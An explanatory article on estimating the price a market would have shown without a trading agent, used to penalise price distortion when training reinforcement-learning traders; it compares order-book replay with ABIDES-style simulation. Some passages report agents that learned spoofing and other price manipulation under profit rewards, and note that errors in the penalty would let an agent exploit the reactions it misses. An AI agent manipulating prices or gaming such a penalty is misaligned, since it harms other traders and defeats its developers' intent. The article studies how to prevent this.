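# Estimating the price without a trading agent: order-book replay versus simulated markets that react

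## The price a market would have shown without the agent

A trading agent is a computer program that decides when to buy and sell an asset on an exchange. Its orders affect the price. A large purchase uses up the cheapest offers, and other traders may react to the price rise. The no-agent price is what the price would have been in the same market if the agent had sent no orders. Price impact is the difference between the price with the agent in the market and the no-agent price. Developers who want an agent to make money without moving prices can subtract a penalty for price impact from its training reward.

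Developers need the no-agent price to compute the penalty, but nobody can observe it. Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019) point out in *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* that no experiment in a real market can settle what an order did to the price, because nobody can know how trading would have gone on without it. Developers therefore have to estimate the no-agent price, and an agent trained on a poor estimate will learn to misjudge its own effect on the market.

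### Orders, the book and the mid-price

Many exchanges match buyers with sellers through a limit order book, a list of unfilled buy and sell orders. A limit order specifies a quantity and the worst price the trader will accept. If nobody on the other side will trade at that price, the order waits in the book. A market order specifies only a quantity and trades at once at the best prices available. A cancel order withdraws all or part of a limit order that has not yet traded. Cancellations are routine. One hour of real order data that Balch and colleagues used contained 41,554 new limit orders and 38,791 full or partial cancellations.

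They also give a small example of a book, shown here with prices in dollars and the best prices in the top row.

| Shares to buy | Bid | Ask | Shares for sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 585.33 | 585.94 | 200 |
| 18 | 585.32 | 585.98 | 200 |
| 150 | 585.10 | 586.10 | 200 |
| 5 | 585.05 | 586.89 | 300 |
| 300 | 585.01 | 586.95 | 50 |

The mid-price is the average of the highest bid and the lowest ask, here 585.635. The matching engine, the exchange's program for pairing orders, follows price-time priority, which means it fills orders at better prices first and, at the same price, earlier orders first. A new bid at 585.33 would therefore queue behind the 18 shares already there.

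Suppose an agent sends a market order to buy 400 shares. The order buys the 200 shares offered at 585.94 and the 200 at 585.98, which leaves 586.10 as the lowest ask and raises the mid-price by 8 cents. A market order to sell just 36 shares would move the mid-price further, down by 11.5 cents, because the highest bids are for so few shares. The agent can also move the mid-price without trading. A limit order to buy 100 shares at 585.50 becomes the highest bid and raises the mid-price by 8.5 cents. The mid-price falls back when the agent cancels the order.

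These calculations assume that nothing else in the order book changes. In a live market, someone may refill the gap at 585.94 within milliseconds, or may take the purchase as a sign of good news and bid higher.

### Learning from reward, and a penalty for distortion

In reinforcement learning, a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step it observes a state (for a trader, perhaps its holdings, its open orders and recent prices), picks an action and receives a number, the reward. Over many simulated trading days it adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, to raise its total reward, with later rewards usually counting for somewhat less. The developer chooses the reward but does not specify the strategy. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) rewarded an agent with the gain or loss on each position it closed, minus a small charge for every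 message it sent to the exchange.

That agent discovered by itself that spoofing, placing orders with the intent to cancel them before they trade, was the most profitable strategy. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) reports a similar result in a simpler market with no order book. In its model, each trade shifts the price permanently by an amount proportional to the trade's size to the power 0.1, so large trades move the price only slightly more than small ones. Twenty equal purchases raise the price twenty times as much as one does, but selling the whole position at once lowers it by only about 1.35 times the effect of one purchase. A trader who buys in pieces and sells all at once can therefore profit if the immediate cost of trading, which the model charges separately, is small enough. The learning agent started with no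 knowledge of the model, and at moderate volatility it found profitable strategies even from limited data. At high volatility it failed, as did a rival method that had the correct model and only needed to estimate its parameters.

Researchers have changed the reward in several ways to discourage this. In the small decision model of *Learning Unfair Trading* (2015), fining every manipulative action made honest trading the only optimal choice, but this required deciding beforehand which actions were manipulative. Byrd trained a neural network to recognise spoofing in sequences of twenty actions, then multiplied the profit on a closed position by one minus the network's output, a number between 0 and 1. His agent stayed profitable and avoided spoofing. The method requires labelled examples of the conduct the developer wants to prevent.

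A distortion penalty works without a list of forbidden actions or a detector, because it depends only on the price:

reward = profit − λ × |P − P̂₀|

P is the actual mid-price, P̂₀ is the estimated no-agent price at the same moment, and λ (lambda) is a constant the developer chooses to set how much profit each cent of distortion cancels out. At λ = 0, the agent maximizes profit alone. At a very large λ, its best policy may well be to do nothing, since only sending no orders guarantees no impact. Other kinds of penalty carry the same risk. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (2026) describes how a penalty for holding inventory can push a market-making agent towards not quoting prices.

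A developer chooses λ by judgement and can tune it. Errors in P̂₀ are harder to deal with because they directly change the reward. If the estimate misses some kind of impact, the agent isn't penalised for it, and training will favour strategies that rely on it. An estimate that exaggerates impact leads the agent to avoid harmless trades.

### Artificial prices in manipulation law

Regulators also compare actual prices with those that would otherwise have prevailed. The *Futures Glossary* of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and swaps in the United States, describes an artificial price as one that manipulation has made "higher or lower than it would have been" had it reflected supply and demand. The glossary is a public guide with no legal force. The legal test is in the CFTC's *Prohibition on the Employment, or Attempted Employment, of Manipulative and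 Deceptive Devices* (2011), the release that adopted its present rules. To establish price manipulation under Rule 180.2, the CFTC must show that the accused could influence prices and specifically intended a price that did not reflect legitimate supply and demand, that artificial prices existed, and that the accused caused them.

*Assessing Market Manipulation Claims In Energy Markets* (Bredendiek, Leonard and Vasconcelos, 2025) describes one such case. In June 2024 the commodity firm Trafigura settled with the CFTC for 55 million dollars over allegations that included unusually large purchases of fuel oil and "artificially high" index prices.

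Price impact alone does not meet the legal test for manipulation. A pension fund that sells a large holding because it needs the cash will push the price down, and may well know that it will, without intending to create an artificial price. The CFTC decided that recklessness is not enough for liability under Rule 180.2, so that the rule would not catch legitimate conduct. The fund's sale is also part of legitimate supply, so it belongs in the price against which a court would measure artificiality, whereas the no-agent price leaves out everything the agent did. A distortion penalty is therefore stricter than the law on ordinary large trades. A low penalty also does not show that an agent trades legally, because a companion rule, 180.1, prohibits fraudulent schemes whether or not they produce an artificial price.

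### Two prices from one market

Let a stand for the agent's orders and r(a) for the orders that everyone else sends when the agent sends a. The price depends on both, so write it P(a, r(a)). When the agent sends nothing, the others send r(0), and the result is the no-agent price P(0, r(0)). Price impact is then

P(a, r(a)) − P(0, r(0)).

The agent's orders differ between the two terms, and other traders' orders may differ too. The notation also allows a hybrid, P(a, r(0)), in which the agent trades and nobody responds. Replay methods use this hybrid.

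Everything else has to stay the same, including the news, when traders arrive, and their private reasons for buying or selling. In *Exact conditional simulation of Point processes*, Leclère, Ouazzani Chahdi and colleagues (2026) define impact as the difference between the prices with and without the agent, and argue that this difference is meaningful only if the two price paths share the same background randomness. An independent simulation of the no-agent market would mix the effects of the agent's trading "with unrelated market noise".

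The noise can be large. If the price at a given moment varies across simulated days with variance σ², the difference between the prices in two independent simulations has variance 2σ², even when the agent sends no orders. Using the same random draws in both simulations subtracts twice the covariance of the two prices from this variance, and the difference is exactly zero when the agent sends no orders.

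The noise does not average out over a long training run. The penalty uses an absolute distance, so positive and negative errors do not cancel as they would in a plain average of differences. Suppose the noise in the difference follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 cents. An agent with no impact is then penalized, on average, for about 8 cents of distortion. An agent that moves the price by 1 cent is penalized for only about 0.04 cents more. Training would have to detect that small increase in a penalty that is nearly all noise. The developer could average many simulations before taking the absolute value, but this would take correspondingly more computing time.

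Balch and colleagues dealt with the problem by running simulations in pairs. In one run the agent places a large order at step 200 of 1,000, and in the other it is present but does not place the order. Both runs start from the same random seed, the number from which a program generates all its random draws, and each background trader receives the same sequence of draws whether or not the agent trades. If all traders drew from a single stream, one extra draw would shift every later one, and the two runs would diverge for no economic reason. With separate streams, any later gap between the two mid-prices is caused by the order.

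Other traders can act differently in the two runs even when both runs use the same random numbers. For example, a trader might buy with a probability of 30 per cent in a calm market and 20 per cent after a jump in price, buying whenever a random number between 0 and 1 is below that probability. If the number is 0.25 in both runs and the agent causes a jump in one of them, the trader buys only in the calm run. That difference is a reaction to the agent, so it is part of the price impact.

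### Absent from the start, or from now on

"Without the agent" can mean two things. In a whole-episode comparison, the agent never trades. A stop-now comparison keeps everything the agent has done so far and removes only its orders from this moment on. The two give the same result for the single order in the experiment by Balch and colleagues, but they can differ widely for an agent that trades all day. For example, an agent might buy steadily from the opening, raise the price by 50 cents by noon, and then add 1 cent with its next purchase. The price would then be 51 cents higher than if the agent had never traded, and 1 cent higher than if it had stopped just before that purchase.

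The stop-now comparison is appealing in training because it ties the penalty to the decision the agent has just made. The agent is not penalized again at noon for what it did at ten. But it can also move the price a long way in small steps, incurring only a small penalty for each because the comparison is with a market it has already distorted. A developer can close this gap by measuring how each step affects the price at the end of the episode. Each step's baseline is then the outcome of the step before, so the signed effects add up exactly to the whole-episode impact on the final price. This requires a new estimate for every step, and a shortcut that looks only a few seconds ahead will miss slower effects.

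A stop-now comparison also requires deciding whether to keep or cancel any of the agent's limit orders that are still waiting when it stops. If they stay in the book, they can still affect the price. If the simulator cancels them, the cancellation can move the price, as it did with the bid at 585.50.

### Which price is missing

The price a developer has to estimate depends on the data. An agent-free record, from a market in which the agent did not trade, already contains the no-agent price, so the developer has to estimate the price with the agent. This is usual early in training, before the agent has traded in a real market. An agent-containing record, from a market in which the agent did trade, includes other traders' actual reactions, and the developer has to estimate the no-agent price. Such a record is useful mainly to the firm that ran the agent, which knows its own orders. Public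 order data are anonymous, and as Byrd notes, nobody can trace two orders in them to the same trader. Leclère and colleagues both add an agent's orders to a market that never had them and remove them from one that did.

Three approaches can estimate the price without the agent. Replay adds or deletes the agent's orders, then runs the record through a matching engine in its original sequence, leaving everyone else's orders unchanged. Agent-based simulation runs an artificial market twice from the same random seeds, once with the agent and once without. The other traders in it are programmed or learned, and they respond to what they see. Reconstruction uses a statistical model of how traders react to infer background randomness that could have produced the recorded orders, then reruns the market using that randomness, with the agent's orders included or left out.

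## The case for replaying recorded orders without the agent's

Replay needs only a record of everyone's orders and a program that applies the exchange's matching rules. Researchers don't have to model why traders buy or how they choose their prices, because the record already reflects traders' habits, including ones no researcher has described. *JAX-LOB* (Frey, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the difficulty of giving artificial traders realistic behaviour as the main limitation of agent-based simulation, whereas replayed data reproduce the real distribution of orders.

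Matching is also deterministic. Farmer and Zamani, in *Mechanical vs. informational components of price impact*, write it as b(t+1) = A(b(t), ω(t)), where b(t) is the book at step t, ω(t) is the next order or cancellation, and A is the rules of the auction. The opening book and the list of orders therefore fix every later mid-price. If the agent sends no orders, the replays with and without it give identical prices, and its penalty is exactly zero. The two replays also share their background randomness, as Leclère and colleagues require, because both contain the same orders from everyone else.

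Replay results are easy to audit because anyone with the record and the matching rules can rerun a disputed trade and see which orders produced the estimate. *Mixture-of-Experts for Cryptocurrency Order Execution* (Ardaiz, Budati and Habibnia, 2026) checked its replay of Bitcoin order books against a separately written program. Across 500 test episodes and six trading rules, the cash totals agreed to machine precision. *Model-Free Passive Execution via Order-Level Shadowing* (Maciejewski, 2026) replayed a full year of stock-index futures and then reran the same set-up. The average trading cost was 0.0955 ticks per contract the first time and 0.0953 the second, a tick being the smallest step the price can take.

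Replay also takes little computation, because there is no behavioural model to fit. If the record contains none of the agent's orders, the developer can compute the no-agent price once and look it up throughout training, so each episode takes one run of the market instead of two. The data need not take much memory either. *JaxMARL-HFT* (Mohl, Frey and colleagues, 2025) fitted a year of order data for Amazon shares into 4 gigabytes of GPU memory.

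### Feeding the record through a matching engine

A replay starts by loading the opening book. The day's messages do not include the orders that built it, so Balch and colleagues read a snapshot of the book and submit limit orders that recreate it. Snapshots often give only the total number of shares at each price, so Frey and colleagues assume one order at each of the ten best prices on each side and give it a made-up identification number. When a later message cancels an order from before the snapshot, its number matches none in the book, and the program reduces the made-up order at the same price.

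The program then feeds the recorded messages through the matching engine in chronological order. To add an agent to an agent-free record, the developer inserts its messages among the recorded ones. In the environment that Mohl and colleagues built, each step processes the agents' messages first and then a batch of recorded messages (100 in the main experiments). To remove an agent from an agent-containing record, the program skips every message the agent sent.

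Replays without a matching engine can estimate what a trade costs, but they cannot supply a distortion penalty because they give every strategy a price impact of zero. Ardaiz and colleagues replay recorded order books averaged over five minutes. Their agent pays for the depth it uses, but the next book comes straight from the data regardless of what the agent did. Maciejewski's simulator likewise fills the agent's orders against the recorded feed, which those orders do not change.

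*Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025) makes the common criticism that replaying historical data can show neither the direct impact of market orders, which consume the best prices, nor the indirect impact of limit orders, to which other traders react. The claim about direct impact is true only when the program replays prices. When it replays orders through a matching engine, as Frey and colleagues do, it reproduces the direct impact and misses only the other traders' reactions.

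### Trades and cancellations that no longer fit

When a program removes the agent from a recorded trade, it should keep the other trader's order. If the agent's market order bought shares that someone else had offered, the program drops the purchase, and the offer stays in the book until another trader takes it or its owner cancels it. If someone sold to a bid the agent had left waiting, the program drops the bid but keeps the other trader's sell order, which trades with the next bid in the queue. Order data often record such a trade as an execution of the waiting order, under that order's number, so a program that drops every message with the agent's order numbers would delete the other trader's sale by mistake.

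Balch and colleagues instead turn each recorded execution into a full or partial cancellation of the waiting order. When the agent does nothing, this method reproduces the history exactly, but it can hide the impact of an agent that trades.

Suppose a book has 200 shares for sale at 100.02, 300 at 100.03 and 500 at 100.04, with a best bid of 100.00. In the record, a trader buys 400 shares, which leaves the best ask at 100.03. In the replay, an agent buys 200 shares just before that trade. If the program treats the recorded purchase as a market order, the trader takes the 300 shares at 100.03 and another 100 at 100.04. The best ask ends at 100.04, so the agent has raised the mid-price by half a cent. If the program treats the purchase as cancellations, it tries to cancel 200 shares at 100.02 that are already gone, then cancels 200 at 100.03. The best ask ends at 100.03, as in the record, and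 the estimated impact is zero. A developer who wants to measure impact should therefore restore the incoming market orders wherever the data allow.

A replayed cancellation can also refer to an order that is no longer in the book. Farmer and Zamani took three years of order data for three heavily traded shares on the London Stock Exchange, deleted one market order at a time and replayed what followed. Deleting a market order to buy leaves the offer it consumed in the book. A later bid that had waited in the real market may now trade with that offer at once, leaving nothing for its owner's cancellation to cancel. Farmer and Zamani ignore such cancellations, as the exchange does when a real one arrives too late.

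For AstraZeneca shares, about 35 per cent of the deletions produced at least one cancellation of this kind, and the average was 0.73 cancellations per deletion. Each one means that a trader bought or sold shares in the replay that they never traded in reality. The replay still sends that trader's later orders unchanged.

### Which price carries the error

Replay gets one of the two prices exactly right, and the record determines which.

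| Record | Exact price | Price from replay | Estimated impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-free | P(0, r(0)) | P(a, r(0)) | P(a, r(0)) − P(0, r(0)) |
| Agent-containing | P(a, r(a)) | P(0, r(a)) | P(a, r(a)) − P(0, r(a)) |

If the orders were recorded when the agent wasn't trading, the developer has the price without the agent, which nobody can normally observe. The error is in the price with the agent, because the other traders in the replay keep sending the orders they sent when it was absent. The developer is therefore comparing the price without the agent to the price in a market that would not have occurred.

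When the record includes the agent's orders, the error is in the no-agent price, because deleting those orders leaves in every order that other traders sent in response. If a bank raised its bid after seeing the agent buy, the higher bid remains in the replay even though the agent's purchase has been removed.

The observed price is exact only for trades the agent made. During training, the agent's policy changes and it sends different orders, a′. The developer can delete the old orders and insert the new ones, but the estimate is then P(a′, r(a)) − P(0, r(a)), in which neither price is exact. Deletion is therefore better for scoring past trades, and a record made without the agent is better for trying out new ones.

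### Mechanical and reaction effects

The error in deletion replay has a simple form. Start from the true impact, P(a, r(a)) − P(0, r(0)), then subtract and add the price that deletion produces:

true impact = [P(a, r(a)) − P(0, r(a))] + [P(0, r(a)) − P(0, r(0))]

The first bracket is the mechanical effect, in which only the agent's orders change. Deletion replay computes this effect exactly but misses all of the second bracket, the reaction effect, in which only the other traders' orders change.

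In the book from the earlier example, the asks are 200 shares at 100.02, 300 at 100.03 and 500 at 100.04, the best bid is 100.00, and the mid-price is 100.010. The agent buys 200 shares. In response, the seller of the 300 shares raises their price to 100.04, and another trader bids 100.01. The best ask is now 100.04, so the observed mid-price is 100.025. If the agent had done nothing, neither trader would have acted and the mid-price would have stayed at 100.010, so the true impact is 1.5 cents.

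Deletion replay puts the 200 shares back at 100.02. It leaves the other 300 at 100.04 and the new bid at 100.01, since both are in the record. The mid-price between 100.01 and 100.02 is 100.015, so replay gives an impact of 1.0 cent, which leaves out the half-cent that came from the new bid.

All four combinations of orders fit in a small table of mid-prices.

| | Others do not react, r(0) | Others react, r(a) |
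|---|---|---|
| Agent sends nothing | 100.010 | 100.015 |
| Agent buys 200 shares | 100.015 | 100.025 |

The true impact is the change in price from the top-left cell to the bottom-right cell. Deletion replay compares the two prices in the right-hand column. Inserting the agent into an agent-free record compares the two prices in the left-hand column, which differ by only 0.5 cents, a third of the true impact.

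The two replays disagree because of the seller who moved from 100.03 to 100.04. That move raises the best ask only if the 200 shares at 100.02 are gone. The deletion replay puts those shares back, which hides the move and attributes its half-cent effect to the agent's order. The insertion replay never contains the move. The size of the mechanical effect depends on which orders the developer holds fixed, so a figure for it means little unless those orders are specified.

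Farmer and Zamani measured a similar split. For AstraZeneca, a market order initially moved the price by about 0.17 of the average gap between bid and ask, and this movement was entirely mechanical. After a hundred orders and cancellations, the total movement had grown to slightly more than 0.3 of the average gap, while the mechanical part was shrinking towards zero.

Farmer and Zamani call the rest of the total informational impact. It includes any reactions to the order, but also movements that would have happened anyway, because they measured the total from the price just before the order. If good news leads fifty investors to buy independently, the price rises after each purchase even though none of them reacted to another. Farmer and Zamani could not separate such common causes from reactions and thought that both were probably at work. Their figures show that replay leaves much of the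 later price movement unexplained, but not how much of it the order caused.

### Replay can err in either direction

In the worked example, the other traders follow the agent. After it buys, one bids higher and another asks for more, which pushes the price up further, so replay understates the impact of the purchase. An agent trained on that estimate could profit from prompting others to buy while being penalized only for the shares it bought itself.

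Other reactions push the price back. Suppose that after the agent buys the 200 shares at 100.02, a seller who would otherwise have stayed away offers another 200 at the same price. The mid-price returns to 100.010, and the true impact is zero. Insertion replay doesn't include the new seller's order, so it leaves the best ask at 100.03 and gives an estimated impact of half a cent.

Deletion replay gives the correct mid-price at first, 100.010. It has 400 shares at 100.02, made up of the 200 the agent bought and the 200 the seller added. Then another trader, who would have bought in any case, takes 200 shares. In the observed market this empties the price level and raises the mid-price to 100.015. The same would have happened without the agent, because there would have been only 200 shares at 100.02 to begin with. In the replay, 200 shares remain at that price and the mid-price stays at 100.010.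 Deletion replay gives an impact of half a cent when the true impact is zero, because it keeps the extra supply that the agent's purchase attracted.

Both kinds of behaviour occur in real markets. *Limit-order book resiliency after effective market orders* (2016) examined how order books on the Chinese stock market recover after different types of market order. After the most aggressive purchases, new sell orders did more than new buy orders to close the gap between bid and ask, which pulls the price back. After less aggressive purchases, new buy orders did more, which pushes the price further up. If these orders were reactions to the purchase, replay's error can change direction depending on the kind of order the agent sends, so a developer cannot correct it by multiplying every estimate by the same number.

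Weber and Rosenow (2003), in *Order book approach to price impact*, found that the refilling can be large. They studied ten heavily traded shares on Island, a US electronic market. From the average order book, they calculated how far a given volume of purchases would move the price if nobody added orders. The calculated movement was four times the movement that actually accompanied such volumes over five-minute periods.

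Replay would be wrong by less than a factor of four, however, because part of the difference came from the normal stream of new limit orders, which a replay includes. The rest came from additional sell orders that arrived when prices rose and additional buy orders that arrived when they fell. An insertion replay would lack only the additional orders that the agent's own impact would have attracted.

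### The argument from small orders

Defenders of replay argue that a small agent provokes little reaction. *LOB-Bench* (2025), which tests artificial order data for realism, says that the usual assumption is that orders are small and have enough time between them, and that this fails for large or frequent orders. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* equates assuming that recorded traders do not respond with assuming negligible price impact.

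The agent's impact need not be negligible, because a replay with a matching engine already includes the shares the agent consumes. Only the reaction effect has to be negligible. If nobody changes their orders when the agent buys the 200 shares at 100.02, both kinds of replay give the correct half-cent. If someone does react, the error is no larger than what the reaction adds or removes, which may be far less than a tick for a small order in a busy market.

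It is harder to say how small the agent's orders must be for it to be reasonable to assume that other traders don't react. Maciejewski's algorithm made up about 4.5 per cent of trading in the main comparison, and Maciejewski calls the assumption "mild" at that level. With a delay of five milliseconds, the share rose to 6.9 per cent, and Maciejewski calls the assumption "strained". These are one researcher's judgements about one futures market, not measurements of how anyone reacted, and in some periods the algorithm's share was much higher than the average. The order that Ardaiz and colleagues studied was clearly not small, since it was for 20 units when the ten best bids together typically held 20.9.

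An agent in training also chooses the size of its orders, and a penalty that ignores other traders' reactions may lead it to trade in ways that violate the assumption. A developer can limit this by capping the size of each order and the agent's share of trading, or by adding a fitted impact curve to the replay to approximate the missing reactions.

A cap works less well for limit orders behind the best price. A bid for 10,000 shares at 99.99 doesn't change the mid-price while the best bid stays at 100.00. Replay estimates no impact from it until the bids above it are gone, though other traders can see the order and may change their prices at once.

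## The case for simulating traders who react

In a simulated market, the other traders can respond to a large bid waiting behind the best price, because they are programs that can read the order book and change their orders. These programs, called background agents, generate their own orders whether or not the trading agent is present. Running the simulation with and without the trading agent therefore gives P(a, r(a)) and P(0, r(0)), a comparison that neither kind of replay allows.

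Simulating traders who react doesn't require the agent's orders to be small. In *Get Real*, Vyetrenko, Byrd and colleagues (2020) simulated an agent that bought at a rate of half the market's traded volume for thirty minutes, and the background agents responded by the same rules as they would to an order for a single share. The developer can also test the agent in conditions that appear in no historical record. When the price moves, the developer can look up which background agents moved it, what they held and what they believed the asset was worth, none of which is in public order data.

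Simulating traders who react also helps in training the agent. If a purchase prompts others to buy, the agent sees the higher price at its next decision and can learn from it. It can't learn to limit this effect if its training market leaves it out. Amrouni, Moulin and colleagues (2021), in *ABIDES-Gym*, go further and argue that if an agent's trades had no effect on later prices, it would not need reinforcement learning at all. This overstates the case, because the agent's holdings would still carry over from one decision to the next.

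### How ABIDES runs a market

Byrd, Hybinette and Balch (2019), in *ABIDES*, introduced the open-source simulator of that name, which stands for Agent-Based Interactive Discrete Event Simulation. Every participant is an agent, including the exchange, and agents can affect each other only by sending messages. A central program called the kernel keeps all undelivered messages in a queue, sorted by delivery time, and repeats four steps:

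1. It takes the earliest message from the queue and moves the simulated clock to that message's delivery time.
2. If the recipient is still busy with earlier work, the kernel puts the message back in the queue for when the recipient will be free.
3. Otherwise the recipient reads the message and acts, usually by sending messages of its own or by setting a wake-up call for later.
4. The kernel treats the recipient as busy for a set computation delay. It schedules each new message to arrive after that delay plus the travel time between sender and recipient.

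The exchange agent keeps the order book and matches orders by price and then time. To trade, a background agent wakes up, requests the latest price from the exchange, and sends an order after receiving it. Other orders may reach the exchange first and change the price.

The simulation originally ran from start to finish without pausing, which made training a learning agent awkward. Amrouni and colleagues changed the kernel so that it pauses each time the learning agent wakes, every minute in one of their environments and every ten seconds in another. The learning algorithm then receives the agent's observations and chooses an order, and the simulation resumes with that order.

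### The fundamental value

Simulated traders need some reason to trade a share at around $100 and not at $5,000. Byrd (2019), in *Explaining Agent-Based Financial Market Simulation*, describes the usual solution, a fundamental value that stands for what the asset is worth given all the news so far. The program determines this series independently of the trading, and nothing the agents do can change it. In the simplest version, the fundamental value at step t is

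v(t) = max{0, κ v̄ + (1 − κ) v(t−1) + u(t)}

where v̄ is the long-run mean, κ (kappa) is the fraction of the distance to the mean that the series covers in one step, and u(t) is a random shock. If the mean is 100, the last value was 102 and κ is 0.1, the next value is 101.80 plus the shock. ABIDES uses a continuous version, the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, from which the program can draw the value at any later time without computing the steps in between. It adds occasional large jumps, called megashocks, to represent major news.

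No trader sees the true value, v(t). A trader who wakes up receives an observation of it with random noise added, and combines this with an earlier estimate, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable. If the error in the old estimate has variance 3 and the noise in the observation has variance 1, the new estimate is one quarter the old one and three quarters the observation. Traders wake at different times and receive different noise, so they disagree about the value, and some want to buy at prices where others want to sell.

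### What each background agent reads

The table lists the main types of agent. Its descriptions of the value, noise, momentum and market-making agents follow Vyetrenko and colleagues. The order-book-imbalance agent comes from minABIDES, a smaller simulator that Byrd (2025) presented in *Multi-Agent Market Simulation for Deep Reinforcement Learning with High-Frequency Historical Order Streams*.

| Background agent | What it reads | What it does |
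|---|---|---|
| Zero-intelligence | A noisy observation of the fundamental value, its own holdings, the best bid and ask | Chooses at random whether to buy or sell and how much profit to ask for |
| Value | A noisy observation of the fundamental value, the market price | Buys if the asset looks cheap and sells if it looks expensive |
| Noise | Nothing | Sends one market order a day, in a random direction and of random size |
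| Momentum | Past mid-prices | Buys if the short-run average is above the longer-run average, otherwise sells |
| Market-making | The best bid and ask | Cancels its old orders and places new ones on both sides of the mid-price |
| Order-book-imbalance | The number of shares waiting on each side, weighted by depth | Trades when the imbalance is large, expecting the price to move towards the side with less demand |

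Despite the name, zero-intelligence agents in these simulations do some calculation. In an example from Byrd's explanation, an agent estimates the fundamental value at $100.00 and already owns one share. It values a second share 20 cents lower, at $99.80, because each additional share is worth less to it. It then draws a random profit margin of 25 cents, so it plans to bid $99.55. It will accept half that margin if it can trade at once, so it buys immediately if someone is offering a share at $99.67 or less.

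Now suppose the learning agent has just bought the last shares offered at $99.67, so the best ask is $99.70. The zero-intelligence agent bids $99.55 and waits. Without the learning agent, the best ask would still be $99.67 and the zero-intelligence agent would have bought immediately. Many small changes like this one make r(a) differ from r(0).

When the price rises, value agents sell more, which pulls it back towards the fundamental value, while momentum agents buy and push it further up. The market maker does not estimate the right price, so it places its new orders around the current mid-price. Noise agents do not change their behaviour. Heuristic belief learning agents use data on which recent orders traded and which did not to pick the price with the best expected profit, so they can respond to an order that never trades.

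Simulated traders don't necessarily react. The value agents in *When Quotes Crumble* (2026), a study that uses ABIDES, place orders above and below their own valuation without looking at the book, so they send the same orders whether or not the learning agent trades. A market made up only of such traders would have r(a) = r(0), and its estimate of impact would lack a reaction effect, as replay's does.

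### Two runs from one seed

ABIDES uses its main random seed only to generate a separate seed for each agent, so Balch and colleagues could keep the background agents' random numbers the same in their paired runs. They left the silent experimental agent in the second run, a sensible precaution because removing it from the list could change the seeds the other agents receive. They ran 100 pairs, with an order large enough to buy everything offered within 1 per cent of the best ask, or to sell to every bid within 1 per cent of the best bid.

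Separate seeds don't ensure that a trader uses the same draw for the same decision in both runs. Draws can still become misaligned within a single stream, as Buffalo, Pearson and Klein explain in *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026).

For example, suppose a value agent draws one random number for the noise in its observation and, only if it decides to trade, a second for its limit price. In the run with the learning agent, the price is a little higher, so the value agent once decides not to trade and skips the second draw. The number that would have set its limit price now sets the noise in its next observation, and all its later draws are out of step with the other run. It may keep making different decisions in the two runs long after the learning agent's influence has faded.

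Timing can cause the same problem. If message delays come from one shared random number generator, each extra message the learning agent sends changes the delays of other agents' messages. Byrd, Hybinette and Balch, in the 2020 version of *ABIDES*, also let users have the simulator measure how long each agent's code takes to run and use that as the agent's computation delay, and minABIDES does this automatically. A seed doesn't control how fast a computer runs, so with measured delays, two runs could diverge even if the learning agent sent no orders. A paired run therefore needs fixed delays.

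Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, found that the correlation between two runs falls quickly once they first differ. They studied disease models, which typically draw all their random numbers from a single generator. ABIDES does not, so its runs should lose correlation more slowly. As the correlation falls, the variance of the difference between the runs' results rises towards 2σ², its value for two independent runs.

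Buffalo and colleagues point out that averages over many seeds remain valid even when the draws are misaligned, but individual pairs lose their meaning. A distortion penalty computed from individual pairs therefore includes the noise from misalignment.

One proposal is to make each random number a function of the seed and a label for the decision, such as "trader 17, fifth arrival, buy or sell". The trader then gets the same number for that decision whatever else it has drawn. Klein and colleagues aligned the draws in a related way, and for some applications needed less than a tenth as many simulations to reach the same precision. A developer can also run a placebo test, in which the agent draws extra random numbers but sends no orders. Any gap between the prices with and without this agent then comes from misalignment, though finding no gap doesn't prove that the draws always match.

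Even with perfect alignment, one pair of runs shows the impact under only one set of random draws. A purchase of 100 shares might prompt several momentum agents to buy under one seed and have almost no effect under another. Vyetrenko and colleagues used 120 seeds and 20 trading dates, and reported the median and the range of outcomes.

The developer also has to decide whether to average the impact or its absolute value. Suppose an order raises the price by 3 cents under half the seeds and lowers it by 3 cents under the rest. Its average impact is zero, which makes the order look harmless, but its average absolute impact is 3 cents, which shows that it disturbs the market in an unpredictable direction. A penalty computed separately for each pair will count that disturbance.

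### A programmed reaction in place of the real one

Write r̃ for the reaction that the developer has programmed. A paired run computes

P(a, r̃(a)) − P(0, r̃(0)).

Replay gets one of the two prices exactly right, whereas in a simulated market both depend on invented orders. Some of the errors cancel when one price is subtracted from the other. If the simulated traders value the asset 50 cents too highly in both runs, for example, the difference between the prices may be unaffected. An error in how strongly they respond to the agent does not cancel, because the agent trades in only one of the runs.

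The pull towards the fundamental value shows how large this error can be. Suppose that each minute the traders close a fraction k of the gap between the price p and the fundamental value v, and that other events add a random amount e:

p(t+1) = p(t) + k [v(t) − p(t)] + e(t)

Both runs have the same v and e, so these disappear when one run is subtracted from the other. If d is the gap between the two prices, then

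d(t+1) = (1 − k) d(t), and so d(t) = d(0) (1 − k)^t.

The impact of a purchase that raises the price by 10 cents then depends entirely on k.

| Minutes after the purchase | Impact in cents, k = 0.05 | Impact in cents, k = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 1.1 |
| 30 | 2.1 | 0.01 |
| Sum over all minutes | 200 | 50 |

If the real market had the weaker pull and the simulated one the stronger, an agent penalised every minute would receive a quarter of the penalty it should. It would learn to expect a distorted price to recover within about ten minutes, and trade on that basis.

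ABIDES has no setting for k; the pull depends on how many value agents there are, how often they arrive, how much they trade and how accurately they observe the fundamental value. For their market impact experiment, Vyetrenko and colleagues made the value agents arrive less often, by a factor of about 1.4, to get "a more realistic impact trace". If k is proportional to the arrival rate, this change alone makes the summed impact in the formula about 1.4 times as large. Adjusting a simulation to match what is known about impact is reasonable, but the size of the impact it then produces is partly the researchers' own assumption.

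### Trader mix and memory

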